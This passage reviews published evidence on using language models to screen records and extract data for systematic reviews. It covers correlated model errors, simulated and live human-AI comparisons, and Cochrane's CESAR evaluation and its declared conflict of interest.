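Sanghera and colleagues repeated the searches of 23 Cochrane reviews and tested several models from 2024 on the results. Their percentages correspond to 271 eligible records, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 26 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 48. If the errors had been independent, both models would have missed about 5 of the same records. They both missed 17, which is 65% of the records GPT-4o missed. Meta's Llama 3 complemented GPT-4o better, missing only 13 of those 26 records, but it also kept 22% of the ineligible records, compared with Sonnet's 2%. Under the serial rule, sensitivity with GPT-4o and Sonnet fell to 79%.

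Newer models have not obviously solved this. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, used Qwen and DeepSeek, models from two Chinese companies, to judge full texts for a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching. In a sample with 38 eligible papers, Qwen missed 4, and DeepSeek missed the same 4 and one more. The sample is small and not random, but adding DeepSeek as a second reviewer would have recovered none of the papers Qwen missed. Eicher and da Silva warn that agreement between models is a sign of consistency and shouldn't count as independent evidence that the models are right.

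Running the same model twice helps a little. In the gaze review, two GPT-5.4 runs with the same instructions missed 55 and 54 eligible studies, and 40 of these were the same. The second run found 27% of the studies the first had missed, far below the 77% target. The leader's and assistants' misses overlapped much less, although the team's method of verifying eligibility favours that human pair.

In the example with 5,000 records, two models that each miss 5 studies, with 65% of those misses shared, would together miss about 3.3. This is close to the 3 that two people miss, but almost entirely because the models are assumed to have 95% sensitivity. The second model catches fewer than two of the studies the first one missed, whereas the second human catches ten.

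Voting among several models gives mixed results. With five models, requiring one vote to keep a record is the parallel rule, and requiring all five is the serial rule. In *SciLitBench* (2026), a test of language models on literature reviews, requiring three votes out of five worked best, scoring 0.808 against 0.786 for the best single model. The score combines sensitivity, which has more weight, with the share of kept records that are eligible. Sciurti and colleagues had more success with a majority vote of three small models, which kept all 80 studies that had passed full-text screening in their three reviews.

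In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote. In screening, a team could keep every record that any model includes, but with 15 models it might keep most of the records.

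### Why extraction needs a different calculation

Part of data extraction works like screening. If the human leaves out an outcome and the AI lists it, someone can see the extra entry and look it up. The review loses the outcome only if both leave it out, so the formula for screening applies.

Wrong values are different. If the human enters 14 deaths and the AI enters 41, the team can't keep both, so the one-vote rule has no counterpart. Someone has to choose, and a bad choice goes straight into the meta-analysis. But an error goes unnoticed only if both extractors enter the same wrong value, which adds a third factor:

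P(unnoticed wrong value) = P(first is wrong) × P(second is wrong, given that the first is wrong) × P(the values match, given that both are wrong)

Suppose each extractor gets 10% of 1,000 data items wrong, and the second is wrong on 30% of the items that the first got wrong. Both are then wrong on 30 items. If their wrong values match 20% of the time, 6 errors go unnoticed. If they match 60% of the time, 18 do. The other 24 or 12 items reach the adjudicator, but neither extracted value is correct, so the adjudicator has to go back to the paper to find the right one instead of picking the more plausible of the two.

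Multiple-choice tests give some idea of how often models' wrong answers match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. In another set of answers from 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

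These rates may overstate how often errors would match in extraction, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a random slip in copying a number could produce almost any figure. But many extraction errors are misreadings, which could easily lead two models to the same wrong figure. The rates also concern pairs of models. A person and a model might make the same error less often, which would be a reason to prefer such a pair for extraction.

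Agreement between two extractors can't replace this missing factor. In the review by Eicher and da Silva, two models agreed on about 90% of 29,470 judgements about whether a paper reported a given item, but this doesn't show how many of the shared answers were wrong. A third model settled most of the disagreements and had to copy a supporting passage for every positive answer. The program reset 347 of the third model's 1,545 decisions to negative because the passage was missing. This rule guards against invented entries, but an extractor can still take the wrong number from a genuine passage.

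Extraction errors also come in clusters and vary in size. Someone who swaps the treatment and control groups gets every result from that trial wrong, so an average error rate per item is a poor guide to how many trials contain errors. A missed trial only removes data from the meta-analysis, whereas a trial with its groups swapped counts in favour of the wrong treatment.

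## Tests on reviews that were already finished

The cheapest way to test an AI reviewer is to use a review that people have already finished. Researchers give a model the same records and criteria, then compare its decisions with the recorded ones. They can also simulate a human-AI pair by replacing one person's decisions with the model's and counting how many eligible studies the new pair would have kept. These tests are quick and put no real review at risk.

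A simulated pair differs from a working pair because its human member made every decision without an AI partner. That person read each abstract expecting a colleague to read it too, or knowing that nobody else would. Working with a model, the same person might read faster or leave the hard cases to it. The simulated pair also doesn't have to settle disagreements. Researchers can keep every record that either member kept, or they can use the original team's decision, which is like having an adjudicator who never makes a mistake. A real pair could therefore do worse than its simulated version.

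### People and models paired in the gaze review

Figalová and colleagues' review of the social meaning of gaze allows the most detailed comparison of such pairs. It is a scoping review, which maps a broad field instead of answering one narrow question, so eligibility often depended on interpretation. The team registered its plan in advance. In March 2026, after the leader and the four student assistants had finished screening, the team put the same 1,131 records through GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1, on the companies' ordinary chat websites. Each pair below kept a record if either member did. The fourth column shows how many of the 316 eligible studies both members would have missed if their errors were independent.

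| Pair | Eligible studies found | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and assistants | 310 | 6 | 9.6 | 647 |
| Leader and Gemini 3.1 | 310 | 6 | 8.7 | 762 |
| Leader and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 9 | 9.4 | 648 |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 296 | 20 | 9.7 | 648 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 295 | 21 | 12.5 | 820 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 276 | 40 | 9.4 | 548 |

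The two human screenings together found 98.1% of the eligible studies. The leader and Gemini 3.1 found the same share but kept 115 more records, each of which means another paper to obtain and read. The leader and GPT-5.4 kept almost exactly as many records as the leader and the assistants, but found three fewer eligible studies.

GPT-5.4 was much more useful paired with the leader than with the assistants. It found 45 of the 54 studies that the leader had missed (83%), which is above the break-even rate of about 77% from the crowd trial but below the assistants' 89%. It found only 36 of the 56 studies that the assistants had missed (64%), whereas the leader found 50.

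One possible reason is that the assistants and the model relied on the same text. The team turned its written screening manual into the model's prompt, so both may have misjudged records that the manual covered badly. The leader knew much more about the subject than the manual covered. But the leader also judged all the full texts alone, so the leader's own understanding of the topic determined which studies counted as eligible. This probably makes every pair that includes the leader look somewhat better.

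The set of 316 is incomplete in other ways. Before the comparison began, the leader had removed 4,160 of 5,291 records based on their titles alone, and nobody tested those decisions. The leader, the assistants and one run each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 together kept 922 records for the full-text check, but the team couldn't obtain 63 of the papers. A later GPT-5.4 run picked out 13 records that all four had rejected. The team reread the abstracts and judged 11 clearly out of scope, but could not rule out the other two.

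These rules put the later runs at a disadvantage. Gemini 3.1 was not one of the four screenings, so an eligible study that it alone kept could not count in its favour. Seven eligible studies were each found in only one of the nine screenings, always by a human. Figalová and colleagues caution that this doesn't show models cannot find studies people miss. The review is also unusual, since 28% of its records were eligible and its central concept is hard to define. A review limited to randomised trials of one drug might be easier for both people and models to screen.

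### Different answers from the same model

The two GPT-5.4 runs in the table took place on 17 and 18 March with the same instructions, files and visible settings. They disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible studies. The first run kept 14 of those 29 and the second kept the other 15, so the totals were almost the same, at 261 and 262 eligible studies found. A team that ran the model once would have had no sign that a repeat the next day would change its list of studies.

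How the team supplied the records seems to have mattered even more. When it uploaded them in files of about 100, GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the eligible studies. With all 1,131 in one file, it found 66.8%. Gemini 3 showed a similar drop, from 77.2% to 66.1%. GPT-5.4 found slightly fewer studies, 79.7%, when it worked through groups of ten than when it received files of about 100. Figalová and colleagues did not vary one feature at a time, so they can't say that file size caused the differences. Still, a model's published sensitivity may be far from what a team would get using the same model with a different procedure.

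Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, found far more stable behaviour in GPT-4o, an older model. They ran 50 randomly chosen records through it ten times. Its stated reasons for exclusion sometimes changed, but its decisions to include or exclude did not. They then ran 73 studies from their final list ten times each, and the model made one wrong exclusion in 730 decisions.

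Several things could explain the contrast with the gaze review. Homiar and colleagues used the model through a programming interface, which let them set its randomness to zero, and they broke the criteria into yes-or-no questions. Their topic was narrower, and most randomly chosen records in a broad search are easy to reject. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a perfectly consistent model repeats its mistakes, but it does give a team a fixed procedure to test once and then report.

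### Simulated second screeners

Two conference abstracts directly test replacing one human screener with AI. In *AI as a Second Reviewer* (2026), Tran used a completed scoping review in which two of three trained reviewers had screened each of 2,879 abstracts. GPT-4o classified the same abstracts by the same criteria. It included 80% of the abstracts that the reviewers had finally agreed to include, but only 24% of the abstracts it included were among those the reviewers had chosen. When Tran replaced one of the reviewers with the model, the resulting pairs matched the original consensus on more than 96% of abstracts.

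Overall agreement is a poor guide when most records are irrelevant, so the last figure is weaker support than it seems. The remaining 4% could amount to 115 abstracts, and Tran does not report how many of them belonged in the review. That number would also depend on how the simulation settled disagreements. If it used the original decision whenever the human and the model differed, only errors that both made could be counted.

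Tran also measured agreement between individual reviewers using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 between human reviewers, and from 0.19 to 0.44 between the model and the human reviewers. Tran describes the model's scores as within the human range, although the lowest is below it. The human scores are also low, which suggests that the criteria were hard to apply and that a different set of reviewers might have reached a different consensus.

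The other abstract comes from IQVIA, a company that conducts reviews commercially. In *Optimizing the Integration of AI in a Complex Systematic Literature Review*, Kuang, Mendes Pereira and colleagues (2026) compared several arrangements on 862 abstracts and 204 full texts, using two human reviewers' decisions as the reference standard. They had refined the prompts for their GPT-4 system on 30 records.

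| | Sensitivity on abstracts | Sensitivity on full texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | about 90% | 78% |
| One human and AI | 98% | 100% |

The pair did well at both stages, but it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed, because Kuang and colleagues do not report the sensitivity of the single human screener they also tested. On full texts, the human must have found every eligible study that the AI missed, more than a fifth of the total, and may have found all the others too, in which case the AI added nothing to sensitivity. If the human in the pair was also one of the two people who set the reference standard, the pair may have done well simply because that person's decisions were being judged partly against their own.

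The disagreements provide better evidence for the AI. The human and AI pair differed from the reference standard on about 51 abstracts, and a second check found that the reference standard was wrong on 18 of them. So replacing one of the two people with a model would have improved the decision in roughly a third of the disagreements. Kuang and colleagues don't say how many of the 18 were eligible studies that both people had excluded, which would be the most valuable corrections.

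### Triage in a living review

Anyone testing triage has to look closely at the records that the model removes. Homiar and colleagues did this for a living systematic review, which is updated as new studies appear. The review covers drugs that act on the brain chemical dopamine as a treatment for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, in people with depression. They wrote prompts using part of the original search, tested them on the rest, and applied them to two later updates.

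| | Records people had to screen | Left after triage | Sensitivity for records kept on abstract | Sensitivity for studies finally included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 11,939 | 3,004 | 91% | 100% (60 studies) |
| First update | 167 | 35 | 100% | 100% (1 study) |
| Second update | 334 | 48 | 58% | 100% (2 studies) |

The 58% and the 100% in the last row describe the same decisions. People had kept 12 records from the second update based on their abstracts, and the model excluded 5 of them. People later rejected all 5 after reading the full text, so the model would have saved the team that reading without losing a study. In the original search, the model excluded 25 of the 290 records that people had kept. None of the 25 were eligible, whereas a random 25 would have included about 5 eligible records.

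The perfect score is based on 63 studies, so the 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity extends down to about 94%. The two updates add almost no evidence, since they contained only three eligible studies between them. The score was also calculated on the assumption that the human list is complete.

The result also depends on prompts that Homiar and colleagues fitted to this review. They used 1,045 records to develop the prompts, and at first they aimed to catch every relevant record in each batch. The final version names two antidepressants so that the model will count them as drugs involving dopamine. That effort can be worthwhile in a living review, which uses the same prompts for every update. A team starting on a new question has no screened records from which to learn that it needs such a clause. The model also couldn't screen the 1,151 records in the original search that had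 no abstract, so people would still have to read those.

A test across several reviews gives a better idea of what to expect on a new topic. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, 2026) ran three models on five reviews from one department in Bangkok, two published and two still in progress. They refined the prompts for each review with only five example records, two eligible and three ineligible. The ranges below show the lowest and highest sensitivity across the five reviews.

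| Model and release date | Titles and abstracts | Full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 90% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 90% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 (September 2024) | 77% to 89% | 67% to 90% |

A model could thus find every eligible study in one review and miss a tenth of them in another. The full-text figures also overstate how well the models would do alone, because Looareesuwan and colleagues put every eligible study that a model had missed at the abstract stage back into the full-text test. They wanted to know how well the model could assist a second reviewer at each stage. A model with 90% sensitivity at both stages would find only 81% of the eligible studies if nobody restored its misses.

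The models were already old when the paper appeared in August 2026. Their makers have since released newer ones, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 also have successors. A newer model may well do better, but a team can't assume that a prompt tuned for one version will work as well on the next.

### GPT-5 as a check on two people

The idea of using a machine to look for human screening errors is older than today's language models. Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, applied machine learning to a review of animal studies to reduce both workload and human error.

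In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) tried GPT-5 in a similar role on full texts about three questions in orthopaedic surgery. Two people and the model each judged 251 papers. A senior colleague then ruled on every paper where the two people disagreed with each other or the model disagreed with them. The team ran new searches for the test rather than using papers from a finished review, but as in the other tests, the model's answers did not affect any published result.

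The two people disagreed with each other on seven papers, and in all seven the senior colleague sided with GPT-5. The model also contradicted seven decisions on which both people had agreed:

| GPT-5's objection | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People should have excluded the paper | 3 | 2 |
| People should have included the paper | 1 | 1 |

More than half of the objections were correct, compared with one in 75 in the hypothetical search of 5,000 records. Full texts give a model more information than abstracts do. GPT-5 had also selected these papers from their titles and abstracts, so few were obviously irrelevant. A person who finds four of seven objections justified will probably take the next one seriously.

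However, the check mostly removed ineligible papers, such as a study of elbow fractures in children that included some 19-year-olds. It recovered one of the 39 eligible studies, which both people had missed. If the team had excluded every paper the model recommended excluding, it would have lost two eligible studies and been worse off. Vivekanantha and colleagues suspect that, for one of the two, the software that converts PDFs to plain text had dropped the patients' ages.

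GPT-5's sensitivity was 100% on the first topic. On each of the others it missed 1 of 15 studies, a sensitivity of 93%. With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval around 93% runs from 68% to nearly 100%. Nobody rechecked the papers on which the model and both people agreed, so any errors all three made would have gone unnoticed. Because the model checked the work of two reviewers, the test doesn't show how it would perform when checking the work of only one, who would make more mistakes for it to find.

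### Claims for AI as sole reviewer

The boldest claims are about otto-SR, a University of Toronto system that screens records, extracts data and judges each study's risk of bias. Christian Cao and colleagues described it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint they have since revised. They tested it in stages on finished reviews and compared it with graduate-level researchers doing the same work.

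| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity (5 reviews, 32,357 records) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction: accuracy (7 reviews, 4,495 data points) | 93.1% | 79.7% |

In the last stage, the researchers used the system to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It went through 146,276 records and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. When they recalculated the results, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it.

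In a conference abstract of the same title (2026), Cao claimed "superhuman performance" and said otto-SR outperformed "traditional dual human workflows". But the human researchers in that test had a sensitivity of only 81.7%, below the 86.6% of a single volunteer in the crowd trial and far below the 97.5% of a pair. The two tests differ, since the otto-SR comparison used the decisions after full-text screening as its standard. Still, a system with a sensitivity of 96.7% would be roughly level with the crowd trial's pairs.

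The count of 114 against 64 also needs care, because an update adds studies that appeared after the original search. Only studies that the original authors overlooked are evidence of human error, and the preprint's abstract does not count these separately. The three changed results have the same problem, because a new trial can alter a meta-analysis however well people screened the old trials.

People also took part in the last stage. According to the revised preprint, two reviewed all the discrepancies, and the new meta-analyses used data they had verified. The conference abstract leaves this out and attributes the new findings to otto-SR. Because two people examined its disputed decisions, otto-SR was not a sole reviewer, and the three changed results can't show what results it would have produced alone.

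Cao and colleagues report that otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per Cochrane review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25). With 12 reviews, that range is consistent with nine losing no studies and three losing at least one, which the median alone doesn't show.

Testing on published reviews carries a further risk, known as leakage. A language model's training text may include the review on which researchers later test it. A Cochrane review lists its included studies and their results, so a model trained on it could reproduce some of the answers, and its score would overstate how well it would do on a new question. Figalová and colleagues avoided part of this problem because nobody had yet published the list of studies in the gaze review, but they could not check whether the models had been trained on the individual papers.

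Outsiders cannot easily settle these doubts by testing the system themselves. The *Otto-SR* entry on the University of British Columbia's wiki lists it as unreleased as of 2026. The entry also lists GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model with newer successors, as one of the system's components.

Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, similarly reports that its own product has 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity on abstracts, compared with 98% and 69% for two human reviewers. The human figures match, after rounding, those of the pairs in the crowd trial. If they come from that trial, the people and the machine screened different records, and the gap in specificity may be due more to the number of borderline abstracts in each set than to the screeners.

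Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable figures from their own review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, in which two of Meta's Llama models screened 1,888 records in place of two people. Human reviewers settled conflicts and checked decisions for which a model gave a confidence below 80%. In a comparison with human decisions on 150 records, 80 of them relevant, one model missed 16 of the relevant records and the other missed 26. The number that both models missed could be anywhere from 0 to 16, depending on the overlap.

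In the random sample of 150 records, 53% were relevant, but only 21% of all the records went on to the full-text stage. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the screening discarded many more relevant records than the sensitivities imply.

### AI as the second extractor

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Elicit or ChatGPT could replace one of the two people who extract data. The study used 30 articles from three reviews and compared each tool's output with data that two people had extracted. The figures below are for recall, the share of the human data that the tool also found.

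| | Study design | Population | Variables specific to the review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 100% | 100% | 77% | 92% |
| ChatGPT | 90% | 97% | 80% | 89% |

The overall figures weight the three groups equally. But many extraction forms consist mainly of review-specific variables, such as doses, outcomes and lengths of follow-up, and recall on such forms would probably be closer to 80%. Errors in these variables can also most easily change a conclusion.

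Both tools sometimes reported values that were not in the article, which researchers call confabulation. About 4% of data points were invented, four by Elicit and three by ChatGPT. These figures imply that each tool supplied only about 100 data points, so the true rate could be quite different. A person extracting the data independently would probably expose an invented value, but someone who only looked over the AI's completed form might not.

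Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one person and the AI each extract the data, and that a second person only reconcile the differences. This design, an AI second reviewer with a human adjudicator, keeps the two extractions independent, which verification does not. At the recall they measured, the second person would have to resolve roughly one item in ten because of the AI's omissions, and more than one in five among the review-specific variables, in addition to the first person's mistakes.

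Their test supports only half of the proposal, because it measured how often the AI departs from data that two people had already agreed on, not how many errors the AI would have exposed in one person's uncorrected form. Exposing those errors is the purpose of a second extractor. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) had already made a similar case for another version of the tool in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction in systematic reviews*, and they too measured the model against human reviewers.

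Reviewers could have to reconcile far more than one item in ten. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, by Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, compared Elicit with a human reviewer on randomised trials. Elicit's answer was equivalent to the reviewer's in 20.7% of cases and contained more information in 29.3%. In the other half, it matched only partly or differed. Helms Andersen and colleagues also evaluated Elicit, so much of the difference between the two teams' results probably comes from the type of data and how strictly each team defined a match.

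In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) used two models in place of two people. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each filled in 48 fields per study for eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients, taken from a review the group had already published. Both models were fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields, or 82%. The paper's summary reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the detailed counts in the same paper add up to 339 fields, or 88%.

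GPT-5.2 and Gemini often made errors in the same fields. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 fields, Gemini in 21, and both in 15. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in one or two fields. Some of the 15 may be mistakes in the human reference data. The surgeon in training who graded the answers had also verified the reference data and knew which answers came from the models.

In another 28 fields, both models gave only partly correct answers, such as an average without its range. Vivekanantha and colleagues count these as agreement between the models. They suggest using a pair of models for a first pass that people then verify, using disagreements to find the fields that need attention. A person who checked only the disagreements would miss all 28 incomplete entries, as well as any of the 15 errors where both models gave the same wrong answer.

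## Comparisons inside reviews in progress

In a study within a review (SWAR), a team tests a method while the review is still going on. The review's own staff do the work, with whatever training and patience they have, and they face a real deadline, unlike researchers replaying a finished review. If the software can't read a paper, the time the team loses counts in the comparison.

A SWAR can also blind the people who judge errors, so that they don't know which method produced the data. This matters most in extraction, where it is often debatable whether an answer is wrong or just worded differently. In the test on repeat knee surgery, the grader knew which answers came from the models and could have been too generous or too strict without noticing. A blinded grader may still be too generous or too strict, but will treat both methods the same way.

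### Claude's drafts in six reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative live comparison so far, which tested data extraction within six systematic reviews of interventions. Claude extracted the data, and a human reviewer verified it. Separately, people extracted data from the same studies by the traditional, human-only process. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which data then compared the two sets.

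The six reviews contributed 63 studies and 9,341 data elements, about 148 per study. Gartlehner and colleagues measured both methods against a reference standard that they call "enhanced human data extraction" in their preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

| | Claude, then human verification (95% confidence interval) | Human-only (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
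| Accuracy | 91.0% (90.4 to 91.6) | 89.0% (88.3 to 89.6) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6 to 90.1) | 86.5% (85.7 to 87.3) |
| Share of extracted data that was correct | 99.2% (99.0 to 99.4) | 98.9% (98.6 to 99.1) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2 to 2.8) | 2.7% (2.4 to 3.1) |

The AI-assisted method did slightly better on every measure. It got about three more data elements right per study. The two methods had nearly the same number of major errors, about four per study on average.

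Missing data was the most common error in both methods. There were fewer omissions when a person checked Claude's entries than in the human-only process. After that check, 10.6% of the items were still missing or wrong, compared with 13.5% for the human-only process.

The confidence intervals are too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent, but elements from the same study share a paper and a reader, so one misunderstanding often affects several of them. The sample is better treated as 63 studies in six reviews, and a two-point difference could easily change with six different reviews.

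Three versions of Claude (2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) also contributed to the results, so 91.0% is an average over models of differing ability. All three are now old. This is a common problem with live comparisons, because a review takes months and developers release new models in the meantime.

Gartlehner and colleagues name two limitations. Assessing agreement between entries and the seriousness of errors required subjective judgement, and people found it hard to track their time consistently. In the preprint, they concluded that a language model can improve the accuracy of extraction, but in the published article they more cautiously call AI assistance a possible "viable, more efficient alternative". The later wording fits the figures better, particularly those for major errors.

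### What the study leaves open about a second reviewer

The study does not test an AI as an independent second extractor, because Claude went first and a person verified its work. The 91.0% reflects the combined work of Claude and the verifier. A team that wanted Claude to extract data independently would need to know how often it is right where a human colleague is wrong. A form that a person has already corrected can't show that, or how closely the verifiers read the papers.

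The two methods agreed on 77.2% of the elements. The remaining disagreements, about 2,130 in total or 34 per study, give a rough idea of how much work an adjudicator would have. Unverified output from Claude would probably have differed from the human data more often.

Many of these disagreements would not have been worth an adjudicator's time. The two methods had error rates of 9.0% and 11.0%, so errors affected at most 20% of the elements, even if the methods never erred on the same one. At least another 2.8%, about 260 elements, must therefore have differed without either version being wrong, perhaps because one was more detailed. A team using an AI second extractor could avoid some of these disagreements by specifying the wording of each field more tightly, but it would first have to learn which fields cause them.

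The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. If every trial saved that much, a review with 37 trials, like the one on vitamins and Covid-19, would save about 25 hours. Reviewers save this time by checking a draft instead of starting with an empty form. With an AI second reviewer, the remaining person still starts with an empty form, and the team saves the time a second person would have spent filling in another. The team also has to spend time adjudicating disagreements, which would take about half an hour per study for 34 disagreements at one minute each.

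### Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane has begun a broader comparison, called CESAR, that covers title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. The study will compare semi-automated and fully automated work with the conventional process, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently.

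The fully automated approach uses AI as the sole reviewer. "Semi-automated" could mean an AI second reviewer, triage, or a person verifying a model's output. CESAR will therefore help to answer whether AI should replace one of two human reviewers only where the person and the tool make their decisions separately.

The design comes from the adaptive platform trials that tested treatments for Covid-19. A platform trial compares several treatments with one shared control group under a single master protocol. Researchers can drop a treatment that does badly, or add a new one, without starting again. CESAR compares AI tools instead of treatments. Being able to add and drop tools during the study should reduce the risk that software is out of use by the time its evaluation is finished.

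Gartlehner, the principal investigator, gave the practical details in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a 2026 presentation to the US National Academy of Sciences. The team plans to include 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews and randomly assign the tools to them. It set limits in advance for dropping a tool, based partly on a survey of what people expect of AI and partly on the 2025 extraction study. The team will measure time on task from the start of a task to the verified output, so that the total includes any time people spend correcting the tool's work.

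The team will run each fully automated task ten times in a single day to measure stability. In the gaze review, two runs of GPT-5.4 a day apart found partly different studies. Ten runs would show which studies a tool finds always, sometimes, or never. They would not show how the results would change if a team repeated its search months later, after the developer had changed the underlying model.

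The most unusual part of CESAR is its plan to examine how errors affect the reviews' meta-analyses and their ratings of how certain the evidence is. An error rate alone can't measure these effects, because the same mistake matters far more in a large trial than in a small one.

In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner points out that many people accept AI as long as it leaves a review's conclusions unchanged, but nobody has quantified the risk that it will change them. He describes CESAR as the first study to attempt this. Cao and colleagues' recalculations with otto-SR used human-verified data, so they don't show the effect of uncorrected errors.

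CESAR will probably be better at finding serious problems than at ranking good tools, because updates often add few studies. Suppose the updates contain 50 eligible studies in total and each tool handles half. A tool that found 24 of its 25 would have a sensitivity of 96%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to nearly 100%. Measuring how well a tool complements a person would be harder still. At the crowd trial's rate, a single human would miss only about seven of the 50 studies, too few to tell whether an AI catches most of those misses or only half.

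Gartlehner describes the planned analysis as exploratory and descriptive, which suits a sample of this size. The reviews are also a convenience sample, so the teams may be keener on AI than most. Updates have an advantage over reviews on new questions because they start with criteria that people have already applied to hundreds or thousands of records.

### How Cochrane chose the tools, and a declared conflict

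Cochrane received 48 submissions in late 2025 and selected two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more on a reserve list. It says that selection is not an endorsement. It paid the developers a minimum contribution for taking part, which let it hold them to a contract on matters such as data protection.

Nested Knowledge, one of the two tools, has a financial link to an institution involved in the study. RTI International, an American research institute with which Gartlehner is affiliated, has a partnership with Nested Knowledge and made an equity investment in 2024. Gartlehner declares this as an institutional conflict of interest. He says that he has no personal relationship, financial or otherwise, with Nested Knowledge or Laser AI, and that he uses neither in his own reviews.

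To select the tools, Cochrane first scored the submissions on preset criteria, and its AI Methods Group then ranked a shortlist of nine. *Spotlight on Cochrane Methods Groups* (Cochrane, 2026) lists nine convenors of that group, including Gartlehner. Seven of the nine co-wrote the CESAR protocol, so the group that ranked the tools overlaps considerably with the team that will evaluate them. Gartlehner's presentation does not make clear whether he took part in the ranking.

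His presentation does give the scores for one criterion, alignment with the RAISE guidance on responsible AI use. Nested Knowledge scored 8 out of 10, the highest of the nine tools. Laser AI scored 6, while otto-SR, Elicit and two other tools scored 7. Other criteria, such as data protection and compatibility with Cochrane's own review software, presumably made up for Laser AI's lower score.

None of this shows that the choice was unfair. Allocating tools at random and fixing the stopping limits in advance also leave less room for favouritism. But someone still has to decide whether an error is major, and the 2025 study showed that this takes a lot of judgement. If the people deciding know which tool made the error, readers will have reason to ask who those people are.

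CESAR had no published interim or final results by early October 2026. Cochrane began by training two author teams to pilot the protocol, and aimed for interim analyses in mid-2026. In its *Cochrane Methods Report 2026*, dated 16 September, Cochrane still expected findings "later in the year". The University for Continuing Education Krems in Austria lists a project with the same description, led by Gartlehner and due to end on 30 November.

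### Why there is less live evidence on screening

Tahmasebi and colleagues, who are part of the CESAR team, cite an earlier 47-study review in which automation was judged mature for abstract screening but immature for data extraction. Yet the strongest evidence on language models from reviews in progress is about extraction. One reason is that each included study provides about 148 data elements to score for extraction but counts only once in calculating screening sensitivity, so a comparison of screening methods needs many more reviews to reach the same precision.

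Some teams have tested replacing a human reviewer with AI within a single review. In *Human, AI, or Both?*, Younan, Gao and colleagues at the British company Evimed Solutions compared abstract screening by two humans, by a human with AI, and by AI alone. These are the right three workflows to compare, but the result of a comparison in one review depends heavily on the review's topic and on who screened it.

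*Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based tool Covidence in literature screening for guideline updates* reports a prospective test of two functions of Covidence, a widely used program for managing reviews, during updates of two cancer guidelines that needed new searches anyway. One function marks randomised trials with a filter based on Cochrane's trial classifier, and the other applies machine learning to titles and abstracts. The setting is realistic, but recognising trials is easier than the work of a second reviewer, who must also decide whether a trial answers the question.

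Wang and colleagues used two Llama models to do the actual screening for their review of emergency department overcrowding, and concluded that neither was accurate enough to exclude records on its own. No one screened all the records in parallel with the models, so the review can't show whether two people would have found more studies.

Looareesuwan and colleagues tested models on five reviews, two of which were still in progress, but they only compared the models' output with human decisions. Nobody had to work with a model or settle a disagreement with one, so the test did not reproduce the working conditions of a review.

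The same is true of a SWAR planned in *Mapping Evidence on Care Interventions for People Living With Motor Neurone Disease*, a protocol for a regularly updated map of research. GPT-4.1 will screen the records after people have finished screening the full texts, and its decisions will not affect the map. The plan's main strength is that the researchers intend to use the same method in several projects and combine the results in a cumulative meta-analysis. This could eventually provide enough eligible studies, which a single review lacks.

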